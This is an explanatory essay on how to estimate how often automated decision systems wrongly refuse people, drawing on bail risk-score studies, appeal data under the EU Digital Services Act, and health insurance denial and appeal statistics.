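Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict what a typical judge would decide from the recorded facts, then used its predictions to rank defendants for release. This model did much better than the real judges. It should have done worse if judges had departed from their usual pattern because of useful private information. The researchers concluded that, on average, whatever moved the judges case by case (a defendant's appearance, perhaps, or the judge's mood) was mostly noise.

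### A randomised trial of risk scores

The New York study relied on court schedules being nearly random. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) instead randomly chose the hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, at which the judge would see a recommendation and the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on age and criminal history. The judge then either released the defendant on a signature, without payment, or required cash bail. Some defendants pay cash bail and go home, but their behaviour does not show what they would have done with no money at stake.

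The trial doesn't show how many people in either half received cash bail needlessly, but the difference between the halves can be calculated, for the same reason that comparing the strict and lenient judges worked. The lottery gives both halves about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released on a signature. Each of those people either gets a signature release, and the court sees them stay out of trouble, or gets cash bail needlessly. So if the scores lead the judge to make 20 more successful releases per 1,000 cases, the judge must impose 20 fewer needless cash bails. This assumes that the scores affect defendants only through the judge's decision, which would be false if judges told defendants their scores.

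D'Amour shows that the result amounts to a simple formula using two numbers that agencies often have already:

change in cost = (1 + ℓ) × change in failures − ℓ × change in releases

Here ℓ is the weight given to a needless refusal, with a mistaken release given a weight of 1. Failures are people who were released and then got into trouble, and both changes are shares of all cases. In the two-judge example, the lenient judge had 30 more failures and 100 more releases per 1,000 cases. If the two errors are equally bad, the change in weighted errors is 2 × 30 − 100 = −40, so the lenient judge made 40 fewer mistakes. If a needless detention counts a fifth as much as a failure to appear, the change is 1.2 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 = +16, so the strict judge does better.

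In the trial, showing the judge the scores did not significantly change the accuracy of decisions, though the judge agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it. The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests and measures whether people were arrested for a new offense. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the results as an illustration of their method because they used interim data from about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial.

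The researchers also found that the scoring software, if it had made the decisions itself, would have imposed substantially more needless cash bail than the judge. Llama 3, an open-source language model given the same facts, was also harsher than the judge. The researchers then varied how heavily they weighed needless cash bail against a release followed by a new arrest. The judge was clearly preferable to the scoring software when needless bail was counted as at least 1.78 times as bad. Below that, there was not enough evidence to tell which was better.

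### Why the answer for software alone is a range

The uncertainty comes from one group of cases, those in which the judge refused release and the software would have granted it. Let D = 1 if the judge imposed cash bail and D = 0 if not, and let A = 1 if the software would have imposed it and A = 0 if not. If the analyst compares the software with one set of human decisions, and uses no other information about the defendants, the possible difference in cost covers a range whose width is

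width = (1 + ℓ) × P(D=1, A=0)

P(D=1, A=0) is the share of all cases in which the human refused and the software would have accepted. In the 2024 version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the judge decided 943 cases without seeing the scores, and 89 of them (9.4%) were of this kind. On these 89 cases, the judge made 89 more mistakes than the software would have if everyone would have stayed out of trouble after release, and 89 fewer if everyone would have been arrested again. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the difference between the judge's and the software's total mistakes can therefore vary by 178 out of 943 cases, or about 19 percentage points.

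When the judge released someone the software would have detained, the court knows what happened. Cases where they agreed do not affect the comparison, since both were right or both were wrong. The range of possible results therefore grows only when software would accept more of the people whom humans refused.

That can leave very little evidence when the software is much more lenient than the people it might replace. Goh, Rempel and Weill examined 251,917 New York City arraignments from 2021 to 2023, in which judges had a newer risk tool. The tool recommended release without conditions in 79% of violent felony cases, and judges granted it in 25%, so in at least 54% of those cases the tool recommended such release and the judge refused it. If both kinds of error count equally, the range would be at least 108 percentage points wide, out of a possible 200. The tool may well be right about most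 of these people, but comparing its recommendations with the judges' decisions could not show that.

A trial with two groups can narrow the range. Suppose software would accept 600 of every 1,000 applicants. In one half of the trial, staff accept 450 of those 600, of whom 400 turn out well and 50 badly. In the other half, staff accept 500, of whom 380 turn out well and 120 badly. Because a lottery assigned applicants to the halves, each half should contain at least 400 who would turn out well and at least 120 who would turn out badly. That accounts for 520 of the 600 and leaves 80 in doubt. Using only the more lenient half would have left 100 in doubt. D'Amour points out that this improves on the older practice of comparing software only with the most lenient decision-maker.

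D'Amour encountered this one-sided evidence as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that made small loans. The company had repayment records for the loans it had made, so it could easily check cases where the software was stricter than its loan officers, but not cases where the software was more lenient. The errors it could observe cost the lender money, while those it couldn't observe mostly hurt applicants. An agency choosing between two new gates would have the same difficulty. It could precisely measure the gain from a gate that rejects more claims than its staff do, but could only guess at the benefits of one that admits more.

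### Judges who override the software

The New York simulation made software look much better than judges, and the Wisconsin trial made it look worse. Both results can be right, because a tool can rank people well and still do harm if its threshold is set in the wrong place. Kleinberg and colleagues held the release rate or the crime rate fixed and compared how well the software and the judges ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the software's recommendations as they stood, which were strict. Among the cases decided without the scores, the software would have imposed cash bail in 36%, and the judge did so in 25%.

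Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, also compared each judge with software at the same release rate. They studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic region whose judges had long received risk scores and often overrode them. They needed to estimate how often defendants would misbehave if the software released everyone below a given score, including people the judges had jailed. Among defendants below that score, they looked at how misconduct changed from strict judges to lenient ones, then extended the trend to an imaginary judge who released them all. This method goes further than contraction, but it assumes that the trend continues. The results were similar when they extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and used upper and lower limits for the remaining defendants.

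On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with software that released the same number of people. When they overrode the software, about 90% of the judges did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random.

The good judges resembled the others in age, politics, experience and leniency, although far fewer had worked in law enforcement. Their advantage seems to have come from information that the software lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to bad outcomes. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to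 jail other defendants who were low-risk. The good judges also made better decisions than a model that imitated them, which New York's judges as a group had not done.

These findings complicate the usual argument for keeping a human in charge. In this city, letting judges override the software made decisions worse on average, but banning overrides would also have stopped the few judges who improved on it. A court could tell which judges did better than the software only because every judge had been free to override it and many had seen similar cases.

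A recommendation can also change decisions without giving the judge new information. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025) studies a policy Kentucky introduced in June 2011. Judges could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. The new policy added a recommendation not to require money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Albright compared the change in decisions for these defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who received no such recommendation, and found that lenient decisions rose by 50%.

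The policy also required judges to consider the predictions, so some of the increase may have come from judges looking at the risk levels for the first time. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, even though judges had little need for a score to know that these people were low-risk.

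Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame judges would face for visible mistakes. If a release goes badly, the judge takes the blame, but if a recommendation supported the release, some of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation. The results fit this account, but they don't rule out others, such as judges deferring to an official policy. The effect is also unusually large. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, concludes that the tools have had little or no effect on bail and sentencing decisions.

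If Albright is right, recommendations matter most where staff fear one kind of error more than the other. Staff who screen claims expose themselves to criticism when they admit one, so a recommendation to admit would give them some protection. A recommendation to reject would make an already fairly safe choice safer for them, and the agency would be even less likely to find out whether the rejection was correct.

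### What a uniform gate takes away

All the studies that compare judges depend on similar defendants being treated differently, which is hard to defend. In New York, the most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants and the strictest fifth released 60.6%, though they heard similar cases. For some people, going to jail depended on which judge was working that day. Replacing the judges with one program would end that unfairness, which is a good reason to consider it, but it would also end the natural experiment that allowed researchers to detect needless detention.

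In the two-judge example, comparing caseloads showed that the strict judge had needlessly jailed between 70 and 170 people. Suppose software replaces both judges and jails 200 of every 1,000 defendants. With no more lenient judge for comparison, the court could tell from the software's records only that between 0 and 200 of them were jailed needlessly. The software might be making fewer mistakes than either judge, but the court could no longer check whether it was.

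The court could run the software on the lenient judge's past cases and count how many people it would have jailed who in fact returned to court. That evidence gets weaker as the law, the police and the kinds of people arrested change, and no new evidence replaces it. The problem could also spread beyond one institution. Two agencies with their own staff and habits can learn from each other's differences, but not if both buy the same software and use the same threshold.

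Software that only advises can have a milder version of the same effect. In Wisconsin, the judge disagreed with the recommendation in about 30% of cases without seeing it and in about 25% after seeing it, which still left plenty of disagreement to study. If a manager began asking staff to explain every override, they might stop overriding the software, and the agency could no longer tell whether any of them could improve on it, as 10% of judges did.

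Some variation can remain after automation. An agency that introduces software one office at a time can compare offices during the rollout, but only if their claims are similar. An agency that changes its threshold can treat the looser period as the lenient judge and the stricter period as the strict one, provided that incoming claims have not changed. Claims below every threshold the agency has used would still go unread unless it admitted some at random.

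## What successful appeals reveal about wrongful refusals

A rejected claim can still reach an adjudicator if the claimant appeals. Suppose that of the 6,000 people the example agency rejected, 300 appeal and 180 win. The agency's overturn rate, the share of appealed refusals that it reverses, is then 60%. That rate covers only the 300 refusals that were appealed, so it doesn't show that 60% of all 6,000 were wrong.

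If the officials who hear appeals always decide correctly, 180 of the rejections were wrong and 120 were right. Nobody has reviewed the other 5,700, so the number of wrong rejections could be anywhere from 180 (3% of the agency's rejections), if those 5,700 were all right, to 5,880 (98%), if they were all wrong. Recall, the share of valid claims that the gate admits, could be anywhere from 34% to 94%. Before anyone appealed, the range was 33% to 100%.

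The successful appeals rule out the lowest estimate of wrongful rejections but barely change the highest. Of the two agencies with identical records, agency A wrongly rejected 60 claims and agency B wrongly rejected 1,200. This agency had 180 deserved wins on appeal, so it must have wrongly rejected at least 180 claims and cannot be agency A. It could be agency B, or it could have made only 240 mistakes.

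| | If 240 rejections were wrong | If 1,200 rejections were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all rejections that were wrong | 4% | 20% |
| Wrongly rejected claimants who appeal | 180 of 240 (75%) | 180 of 1,200 (15%) |
| Rightly rejected claimants who appeal | 120 of 5,760 (2.1%) | 120 of 4,800 (2.5%) |
| Overturn rate | 60% | 60% |
| Recall | 93% | 71% |

The overturn rate is the same in both columns because it depends on who appeals as well as on how many rejections were wrong:

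wins ÷ losses = (wrong rejections ÷ right rejections) × (appeal rate of the wrongly rejected ÷ appeal rate of the rightly rejected)

If 300 of 6,000 refusals are appealed and every appeal is decided correctly, the ratio of wins to losses equals the ratio of wrongful to correct refusals, multiplied by how many times as likely wrongly refused people are to appeal. With 240 mistakes this could be 1/24 × 36, and with 1,200 it could be 1/4 × 6. Both equal 1.5, or 180 wins to 120 losses. The overturn rate equals the error rate only if wrongly and correctly refused people are equally likely to appeal. It is probably higher in most places, since people who know they have a good case have more reason to appeal. It could be lower on a platform where spammers contest every removal and ordinary users give up.

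### When appeals rise or fall

Suppose the number of successful appeals drops from 180 to 90 the following year. That would happen if the agency cut its wrongful refusals from 1,200 to 600 and 15% of those claimants still appealed. It would also happen if the agency still wrongly refused 1,200 claimants but introduced a longer appeal form that only 7.5% of them completed. The number would also fall if the agency told its appeal officers to be stricter.

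A rise in appeals is just as ambiguous. Appeals Centre Europe, an out-of-court body that hears complaints about social media platforms, received nine times as many eligible cases in March 2026 as in April 2025, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Between those months, it started accepting cases about Instagram and about suspended accounts, and campaign groups began sending it cases in bulk, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that platforms made more mistakes.

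It helps to look at removals, appeals and successful appeals together. Davy reports in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. Appeals stayed level but successful appeals more than doubled, so the number of appeals alone would not have shown the change. The additional successful appeals suggest that Meta wrongly removed more posts, though perhaps not a larger share of the posts it removed.

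A few months later, Meta began requiring more confidence before removing a post, and removals, appeals and restored posts all fell. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that US enforcement mistakes had fallen by half, but did not explain how it had measured the reduction. One would expect fewer restorations if that is true, but also if Meta removed fewer posts and was wrong about the same share of them.

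### A lower bound that needs no sample

The 180 successful appeals set a minimum for the number of wrongful rejections, but they cannot show the total. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) turn this minimum into a test that a platform could run on its own records. All three work at Meta. Their paper is purely theoretical, and they have not tried the test on real data.

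Let D be the number of posts that software removed, R the number of those removals that the platform reversed on appeal, and F the unknown number that were wrong. If every reversal corrects a mistake, F is at least R. Some reversals may not be admissions of error, so let ε be the share that are not. Then

F ≥ (1 − ε) × R

Now suppose the platform has promised in advance that at most a share b of its removals will be wrong, which the paper calls an error budget. It has broken that promise if

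(1 − ε) × R ÷ D > b

The paper gives the example of a platform with one million removals, 47,000 reversals and an error budget of 3%. The budget allows 30,000 wrongful removals, but the platform has conceded 47,000 by reversing them. To argue that it stayed within budget, it would have to show that at least 17,000 of those reversals, or 36.2%, did not correct real errors. Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing this break-even figure so that readers can judge whether it is plausible.

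The lower bound on wrongful refusals counts only mistakes that the platform has already admitted, so it holds even though people who appeal are unlike those who don't. If confident, well-educated users file most of the appeals, the mistakes made against everyone else are missing from the count, and the true total is further above the minimum. This difference does make appeal records unsuitable for estimating an error rate. The platform need not wait until all the appeals are in to use the lower bound, because later appeals cannot reduce it. In the illustration, reversals pass 30,000 after about 64% of them have arrived.

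The bound also requires that the reversals belong to the same set of removals as D and that each be counted only once. Suppose a platform removes far fewer posts in March than in February. If it divides March's reversals by March's removals, it will include many reversals of February's decisions and may appear to have missed a target that it met.

The person hearing the appeal must also apply the same standard to the same evidence. If a platform restores posts as a goodwill gesture, or whenever the reviewer is in doubt, it reverses some removals that were right under its rules. In the benefit example, if 120 of the 180 wins were granted as goodwill, the minimum number of wrongful refusals falls to 60, and the agency could be agency A after all.

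Appeals won with new evidence are harder to classify. Agarwal and colleagues exclude them because they want to know whether the original decision was right on the evidence available. But a valid claim, as defined earlier, is one that a competent adjudicator with the full evidence would grant. A woman who wins her maternity pay by producing a payslip that the software never asked for had a valid claim all along. The agency's original refusal should count as a wrongful rejection, even if the software handled the original file correctly.

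The test can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. If the software and the appeal reviewers misread a rule in the same way, the reviewers will uphold the software's mistakes and reverse few refusals. A platform could also pass the test by granting fewer appeals.

Agarwal and colleagues show that the natural way of comparing reversals with a random audit of removals doesn't reliably detect bad moderation. The platform would raise an alarm if reversals exceeded the largest number of errors consistent with the audit. But when moderation gets worse, a sound audit finds more errors, so the alarm level rises too. With a 97.5% confidence limit, the alarm would sound at most 2.5% of the time, however bad the moderation was. An alarm would therefore point to a flaw in the audit or the records.

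### Appeals against removals in the EU

The largest public record of appeals exists because of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. A platform that removes a post, limits its reach or suspends an account must give the user a statement of reasons and send a copy to a public database. The user has six months to complain to the platform. Software may make the original decision, but the Act forbids platforms to decide complaints by software alone and requires qualified staff to supervise those decisions. It is unclear whether this requires a person to read every complaint. Enarsson (2025) concludes in *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised* that EU rules in effect demand a mix of automation and human oversight, but rarely spell out the need for a human to consider context.

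Software makes most of the original decisions. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts in the EU in the first half of 2025. Software made 81% of these removals, including 99% of those for spam but 11% of those for violence and incitement. According to the trade publication Social Media Today, TikTok removed about 104 million posts in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

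In the Digital Services Act's first two years, users appealed 165 million content moderation decisions to platforms, which reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Even if a third of those reversals were made out of goodwill, platforms would have corrected more than 30 million mistakes, and the total number of mistakes could be far larger.

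Reversal rates vary widely between companies. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog analysis of official data for the second half of 2025, puts the rate at 9.6% for YouTube, 46.2% for TikTok and 93.5% for the online shop SHEIN. YouTube's rate might be low because it removes posts carefully, judges complaints strictly, or receives many hopeless complaints. There is some evidence for the last explanation, since YouTube issued about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in those six months. These suspensions may also stop users from complaining later when they have a good case.

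The lower bound is hard to apply from outside a company, as TikTok's figures show. TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions in the second half of 2025. It reported that 97.6% of its automated removals were correct, which implies that 2.4% were wrong. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared companies' own reports with the public database. TikTok reported taking 259 million actions on its own initiative against breaches of its terms, but the database listed only 169 million. The reversals equal 2.8% of the larger number and 4.2% of the smaller one, both above the implied 2.4%.

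TikTok may therefore have made more mistakes than it reported, or the counts may cover different decisions. Users can complain about human decisions, removals from earlier months, or reports that TikTok rejected. With the larger total, the discrepancy would disappear if about one in eight reversals involved one of these complaints or was made out of goodwill. Agarwal and colleagues expect mismatched records to be the most likely explanation when their test finds a problem.

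Such mismatches are common. YouTube reported 30 million cases involving users' content, while the database had 170,000 for the same kind of action. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labeled none of their database entries as fully automated. An outsider can't check an error rate without knowing how many decisions there were or which ones software made.

In late 2025 Meta first published a direct estimate of the share of its removals that were correct, which is the precision of its refusals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram worldwide. By mid-2026 the figures were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta also points out that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all posts, but that figure is low mainly because the company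 never tries to remove most posts. About one removal in ten was a mistake, which is the relevant figure for someone whose post was removed.

### Appeals that nobody decided

Users whose complaint a platform rejects can take it to an independent out-of-court body, whose decisions do not bind the platform. Very few users do this. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided.

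Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. It disagreed with the platform in 1,714 cases and agreed in 1,193, an overturn rate of 59%. In the other 7,378 cases the platform did not provide the content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. Including those rulings would raise the overturn rate to 88%, but a default ruling is not evidence that the platform's decision was wrong. Default rulings would then make up about 81% of the overturned decisions, and this share would be ε in the lower bound.

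Most of the default rulings concerned suspended accounts. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible suspension cases but could review the content in fewer than 150. Among the cases it reviewed, it overturned 35% of suspensions, compared with 52% of removals of individual posts. Because platforms supplied so little of the evidence, 35% is not a reliable estimate of the error rate for suspensions.

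These rulings show that companies' own complaint systems miss some errors. When an outside body correctly overturns a removal that the platform upheld on appeal, the platform's count of reversals leaves out that mistake. The count is still a valid lower bound on the number of mistakes, but the true number is higher.

Appeals can also fail without anyone reading them. In the Oversight Board's cases about explicit AI-made images, Meta's software automatically closed appeals from two users, only one of whom had a valid claim.

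The upper limit of 98% in the benefit example holds only if someone read the 120 failed appeals. If software had closed 100 of them unread, those 100 refusals might also have been wrong, and the maximum number of wrongful refusals would rise from 5,880 to 5,980. The minimum would still be 180. EU reports have a separate category for complaints that led to no decision. A company that recorded its original decisions as "upheld" when nobody had read the appeals would make those decisions look better than the evidence warranted.

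### Posts wrongly left up

Someone who reports a harmful post is also making a claim, and the platform rejects it by leaving the post up. These wrongful rejections are even less likely to be discovered than wrongful removals. A user whose post disappears will probably notice and has a reason to object. When a harmful post stays up, the person who posted it has no reason to complain, and whoever reported it may have forgotten about it. The victim of a faked image may not know that it exists.

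A platform can review a report more or less carefully depending on which form the user fills in. Meta says that people review all formal notices of illegal content on Facebook under the Act, except duplicates, which receive the original decision. But the Oversight Board found that Meta's ordinary system for reporting posts that break Facebook's own rules has closed reports unread after 48 hours. Meta has also begun using language models to take posts out of human review queues when the models are highly confident that nothing is wrong. This frees reviewers for other posts, but if a model takes a post out of the queue by mistake, no reviewer will see it unless someone complains again.

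The share of reports that lead to action is a poor measure of error, partly because companies can count reports differently. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), from the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, found that Facebook took 9 actions for every 100 items that users reported as illegal, compared with 53 at YouTube and 64 at X. Facebook took only 3 actions per 100 items reported by trusted flaggers, which are organisations that regulators recognise as experts on illegal content.

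One notice can list many items, so that figure doesn't necessarily show a failure to listen to experts. Facebook received about 2,200 notices from trusted flaggers in those six months and took 1,116 actions in response, or about 51 actions per 100 notices. Neither figure shows how many of the ignored items were illegal.

Outside reviewers provide better evidence about individual posts. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed more than 2,100 posts that platforms had left up, and decided that 63% broke the platform's rules. For posts that users had reported as hate speech, the figure was 70%. More than 1,000 of the disputes came from three campaign groups. One, the Slovak group digiQ, won 84% of its reviewed cases. Most involved Slovak hate speech that had either got past automated filters or, according to the centre, never been assessed by the platform.

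Campaign groups presumably choose strong cases, so these percentages cannot be generalized to all rejected reports. Still, platforms left up well over 1,000 posts that independent reviewers thought broke the rules. After more than 1,000 rulings on the three groups' cases, the centre knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

Agarwal and colleagues use confirmed user reports to calculate a maximum for recall, which in content moderation means the share of rule-breaking posts that the platform's systems remove. Suppose software removes one million posts, and the platform removes another 140,000 only after users report them. Even if all one million removals were correct, the software caught at most 1,000,000 of 1,140,000 violations, or 88%. Any violations that users didn't report would lower this figure further, so the software must have missed a target of 95%.

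This calculation is easier to get wrong than the one for appeals. The one million must include every correct removal of the kind of post in question, whichever system made it, or the maximum will be too low. The platform must also have read the reports, because any valid report it closes unread is missing from the 140,000. Ignoring reports therefore makes its systems look better.

### What platforms mean by accuracy

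The Act requires companies to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. A standard template, in force since July 2025, asks for accuracy, precision and recall and an explanation of how the company calculated them. Accuracy normally means the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave a post alone. Precision here is again the precision of removals. Trujillo and colleagues collected the figures for the second half of 2025, including these:

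| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

YouTube's accuracy looks excellent despite a recall of almost zero because most posts break no rules, and leaving them up counts as a correct decision. If YouTube calculated all three figures from the same posts, only about 1.1% of those posts broke the rules, and software that removed nothing would also have been 98.9% accurate.

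TikTok must have used a very different set of posts. Its three figures fit together only if harmless posts that the software left alone made up no more than about 3% of the total. TikTok may have looked only at posts that it eventually removed, and counted recall as the share that software caught before a person did. The 93.8% is close to the 94.1% of removals that TikTok automated in the following half-year. If TikTok did calculate recall this way, the figure leaves out harmful posts that nobody removed.

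Snapchat's figures are 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy. Under the usual definitions, that precision and recall would make accuracy at least 89%, so the three figures cannot all describe the same posts. Ranking these companies by accuracy would be meaningless.

The template may have added to the confusion. It calls for accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". Taken literally, that would make recall 100% for everyone and accuracy equal to precision, because software removed every post in the set.

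The law doesn't specify what evidence companies must use to calculate accuracy, either. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a company could define accuracy as the share of removals it did not reverse on appeal. The example agency reversed 180 of 6,000 rejections, so by that definition it would be 97% accurate. If it actually made 1,200 mistakes, only 80% of its rejections were right. Rejecting more appeals would improve the published figure, and nobody could use the appeal records to check it because it was calculated from them.

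In its first report under the Act, *DSA Transparency Report September 2023* (2023), TikTok named the outcomes of user appeals as the relevant measure of its automated moderation. TikTok (2025) later announced an accuracy rate of 99.1% for the second half of 2024. The 91.8% it reported a year later might reflect worse moderation or a different calculation. According to Davy, experts commissioned by Facebook had already advised the company in 2019 to publish reversal rates, but not as its only public measure of accuracy.

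Even a clearly defined figure would be hard to test, because the Act does not require companies to set a target in advance. A company that reports 96% precision has not promised any level of precision, so there is no error budget to compare with the lower bound that reversals provide. Agarwal and colleagues propose that companies publish a target for each type of content, language and period before the results are in. Companies would also publish the numbers of removals, reversals and confirmed reports. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a company could protect itself by choosing an easy target, and suggest requiring it to publish the one it uses internally.

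## Health insurance denials that few patients appeal

American health insurers can deny coverage at two points. Many require the doctor to ask for approval, called prior authorization, before an operation or a nursing-home stay. After a treatment, the insurer may refuse to pay the doctor's bill. Software often makes the first check at either point, and a wrongful refusal usually comes to light only if the patient or the doctor objects. For some kinds of plan, insurers must report how many denials people appeal and how many appeals succeed, so anyone can calculate a minimum number of mistakes, as with the social media platforms.

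### The route of a claim

In autumn 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with persistent bone pain, had a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, traced what happened to the bill at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers. Cigna checks some bills with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which compares the code for the test with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the pair is on Cigna's list, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, signs the denial. Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in batches without opening any patient's file.

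Van Terheyden got a letter saying that the test was not medically necessary, and he appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. The test was meant to find out whether he had one, and he did. He then used his right to an external review. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor who read his records found it justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

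UnitedHealth, the largest provider of the private plans known as Medicare Advantage, reviews nursing-home stays differently. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in a lawsuit discussed below, gives the company's account of the process. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, reviews the patient's documents and can approve care but not deny it. Doubtful cases go to a medical director, who reviews the clinical information and decides.

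| | PxDx, as former Cigna staff describe it | Nursing-home stays, as UnitedHealth describes them |
|---|---|---|
| First check | Software compares two codes | A nurse or therapist reads the file |
| Approval | Automatic | By the nurse or therapist |
| Denial | A doctor signs without opening the file | A doctor reads the file and decides |
| First appeal | Another Cigna doctor | An independent review organisation |
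| Next appeal | An outside doctor | The same organisation again, then a judge |

Unless a doctor reads the file before signing a denial, the software has in effect rejected the claim. A doctor who reads it is adjudicating the claim, but may still get it wrong. The lawsuits against both companies are largely about whether doctors read the files.

In either system, a wrongful denial can come to light on appeal, and the denial letter prompts the appeal. But the letter may give the patient little information on which to base one. When Medicare coverage of a nursing-home stay is ending, the patient gets a notice, but gets a detailed explanation only after appealing. If Cigna refuses a doctor's bill, the doctor can also resubmit it with a different diagnosis code. That may get the bill paid, but it leaves no finding that the first decision was wrong.

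### Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people. About 33 million of them get it through Medicare Advantage plans, nearly all of which require prior approval for expensive services. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by a health policy research organisation, analyses the newest federal figures. Insurers approved 48.7 million requests in full and denied 4.1 million (7.7%) wholly or partly. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers overturned 80.7% of those, again wholly or partly. The share of all denials that insurers themselves reversed was therefore

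0.115 × 0.807 = 9.3%

Insurers reversed about 380,000 denials on appeal, or 9.3% of all denials, and upheld about 2%. Nobody appealed the other 88.5%. If insurers decided every appeal correctly, anywhere from 9% to 98% of denials could have been wrong.

Some of the reversed denials may have been reasonable when the insurer made them because, as KFF points out, the first request may have lacked documents that the doctor later supplied. The federal data show how each appeal ended but not why, so nobody outside the companies knows how common this is. If it explained half the reversals, insurers would have misjudged the file they had in at least 4.6% of denials, but at least 9.3% of denials would still have gone to patients entitled to the care. The larger figure is the relevant one here because those patients had valid claims all along. Insurers may also have reversed some denials to avoid an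 argument, which would lower both figures.

The data also don't show which denials began with software, or what kind of care the patients needed. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, planned to test more detailed reporting in 2026 and expected to extend it to all plans in 2027.

Comparing insurers by the share of requests they deny can mislead, because some require approval for far more services than others. Multiplying KFF's figures for requests and denials gives a different picture:

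| | Requests per 100 members | Share denied | Denials per 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 100 | 12.8% | 13 |
| Humana | 220 | 5.8% | 13 |
| Elevance | 300 | 4.2% | 13 |
| Centene | 290 | 12.3% | 36 |

UnitedHealth denied the highest share of requests, but its members were no more likely to receive a denial than Humana's or Elevance's. An insurer could lower its denial rate by requiring approval for routine services that it always approves.

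Centene also reversed 95.5% of the denials that people appealed, the highest share of any large insurer. Kaiser, which runs its own hospitals, reversed 51%, the lowest share. But people appealed only 1.6% of Kaiser's denials, so the reversals show mistakes in less than 1% of all its denials. Kaiser's doctors may settle most disagreements with colleagues before anyone files an appeal, or its patients may give up more easily.

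### Marketplace plans and traditional Medicare

People who buy their own insurance on the federal website HealthCare.gov appeal far less often. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers denied about 85 million bills from doctors and hospitals in their networks, 19% of those they received. Customers appealed at least 262,982 denials, and insurers upheld 165,863. KFF reports the share upheld as 66%, but its totals give 63%. With either figure, insurers overturned about 0.1% of all denials, which is the minimum share that were wrongful.

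| | Denials | Appealed | Overturned on appeal | Minimum share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 4.1 million requests | 11.5% | 81% | 9.3% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 72,029 requests | 6.4% | 29% | 1.8% |
| HealthCare.gov, 2024 | 85 million bills | 0.3% | 34–37% | 0.1% |

This doesn't mean that marketplace insurers make fewer mistakes, because so few denials are appealed that the true share of wrongful ones could be anything from 0.1% to 99.8%. The denials are also of different kinds. The marketplace figures cover bills for treatment that patients have already had, and only 5% of the reasons insurers gave were about medical necessity. A quarter were administrative, such as a duplicate bill or missing information, and 36% were listed as "other". A doctor can often fix a clerical problem by resubmitting the bill, and KFF doesn't count a bill as denied if the insurer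 paid it after a resubmission. Marketplace insurers are due to begin reporting refusals of prior approval as well, which would allow a fairer comparison.

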